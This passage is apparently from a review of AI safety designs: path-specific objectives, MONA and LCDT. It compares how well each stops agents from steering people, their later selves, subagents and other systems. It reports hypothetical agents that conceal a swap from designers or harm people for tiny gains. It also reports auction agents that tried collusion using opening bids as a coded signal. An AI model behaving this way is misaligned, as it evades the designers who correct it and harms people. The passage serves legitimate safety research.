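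The authors answered that the agent would not hide the swap, because it would not expect an observer to react, so designers could catch the behaviour in training. The commenter replied that the agent would have no reason to reveal the swap either, and that if designers corrected only the cases they noticed, the ones they missed would remain. The authors conceded that LCDT doesn't tell designers how to correct a bad incentive once they have found it.

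The same commenter described an agent that can burn a person's kite. Before acting, the agent expects the person to move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, each with probability one-third. After the cut, the agent must keep these probabilities even when it considers burning the kite. So it predicts that the kite will be gone and that the person will probably still be flying it.

Hubinger accepted this inconsistency because it exists only while the agent is choosing and would not matter to an imitator. It is a serious problem for an agent that acts in the world, because such an agent would do great harm to people for a tiny gain if all the harm came through its effects on their decisions. Hubinger again answered that this behaviour would appear in training, where designers could correct it.

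### Comparing the designs

These works include no tests of MONA or LCDT against an outer training loop. Selecting MONA agents by their results over a whole task could undo the myopia, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. LCDT is a decision rule and does not address how developers select the systems that follow it.

Evidence about other systems is also limited. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built an environment in which two agents competed in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using their opening bids as a code, but settled on competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. The test therefore couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

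In the table, "untested" means that the entry rests on the definition or a worked example.

| Route | Path-specific objective | MONA | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at later steps | Closed for the delicate state if designers cut every arrow into it. Tested in simulation. | Closed after the current step unless approval depends on outcomes. Tested, but not on people's preferences. | Open unless the path runs through another decision. Untested. |
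| The agent's later selves | No gain from steering them through the delicate state, but they exploit changes already made. Tested in a grid. | No reward for setting up their success. Tested in all three environments. An agent with other goals might still do so; untested. | Closed through their decisions. The agent can still prepare the world for them. Untested. |
| Outer training loops | Reduced drift when the selection score included the cut. Tested in simulation. | Untested. | Not addressed. Untested. |
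| Subagents | No gain from a subagent that changes the delicate state, if the diagram is complete. Untested. | Open if the overseer approves a subagent for its expected results. Untested. | Closed through decisions labelled as a subagent's, open otherwise. Untested. |
| Other systems | No gain from their changes to the delicate state, which still occur. Untested. | Open when approval used a frozen model's results. The auction test was inconclusive. | Closed through their decisions, open through what those decisions do. Untested. |
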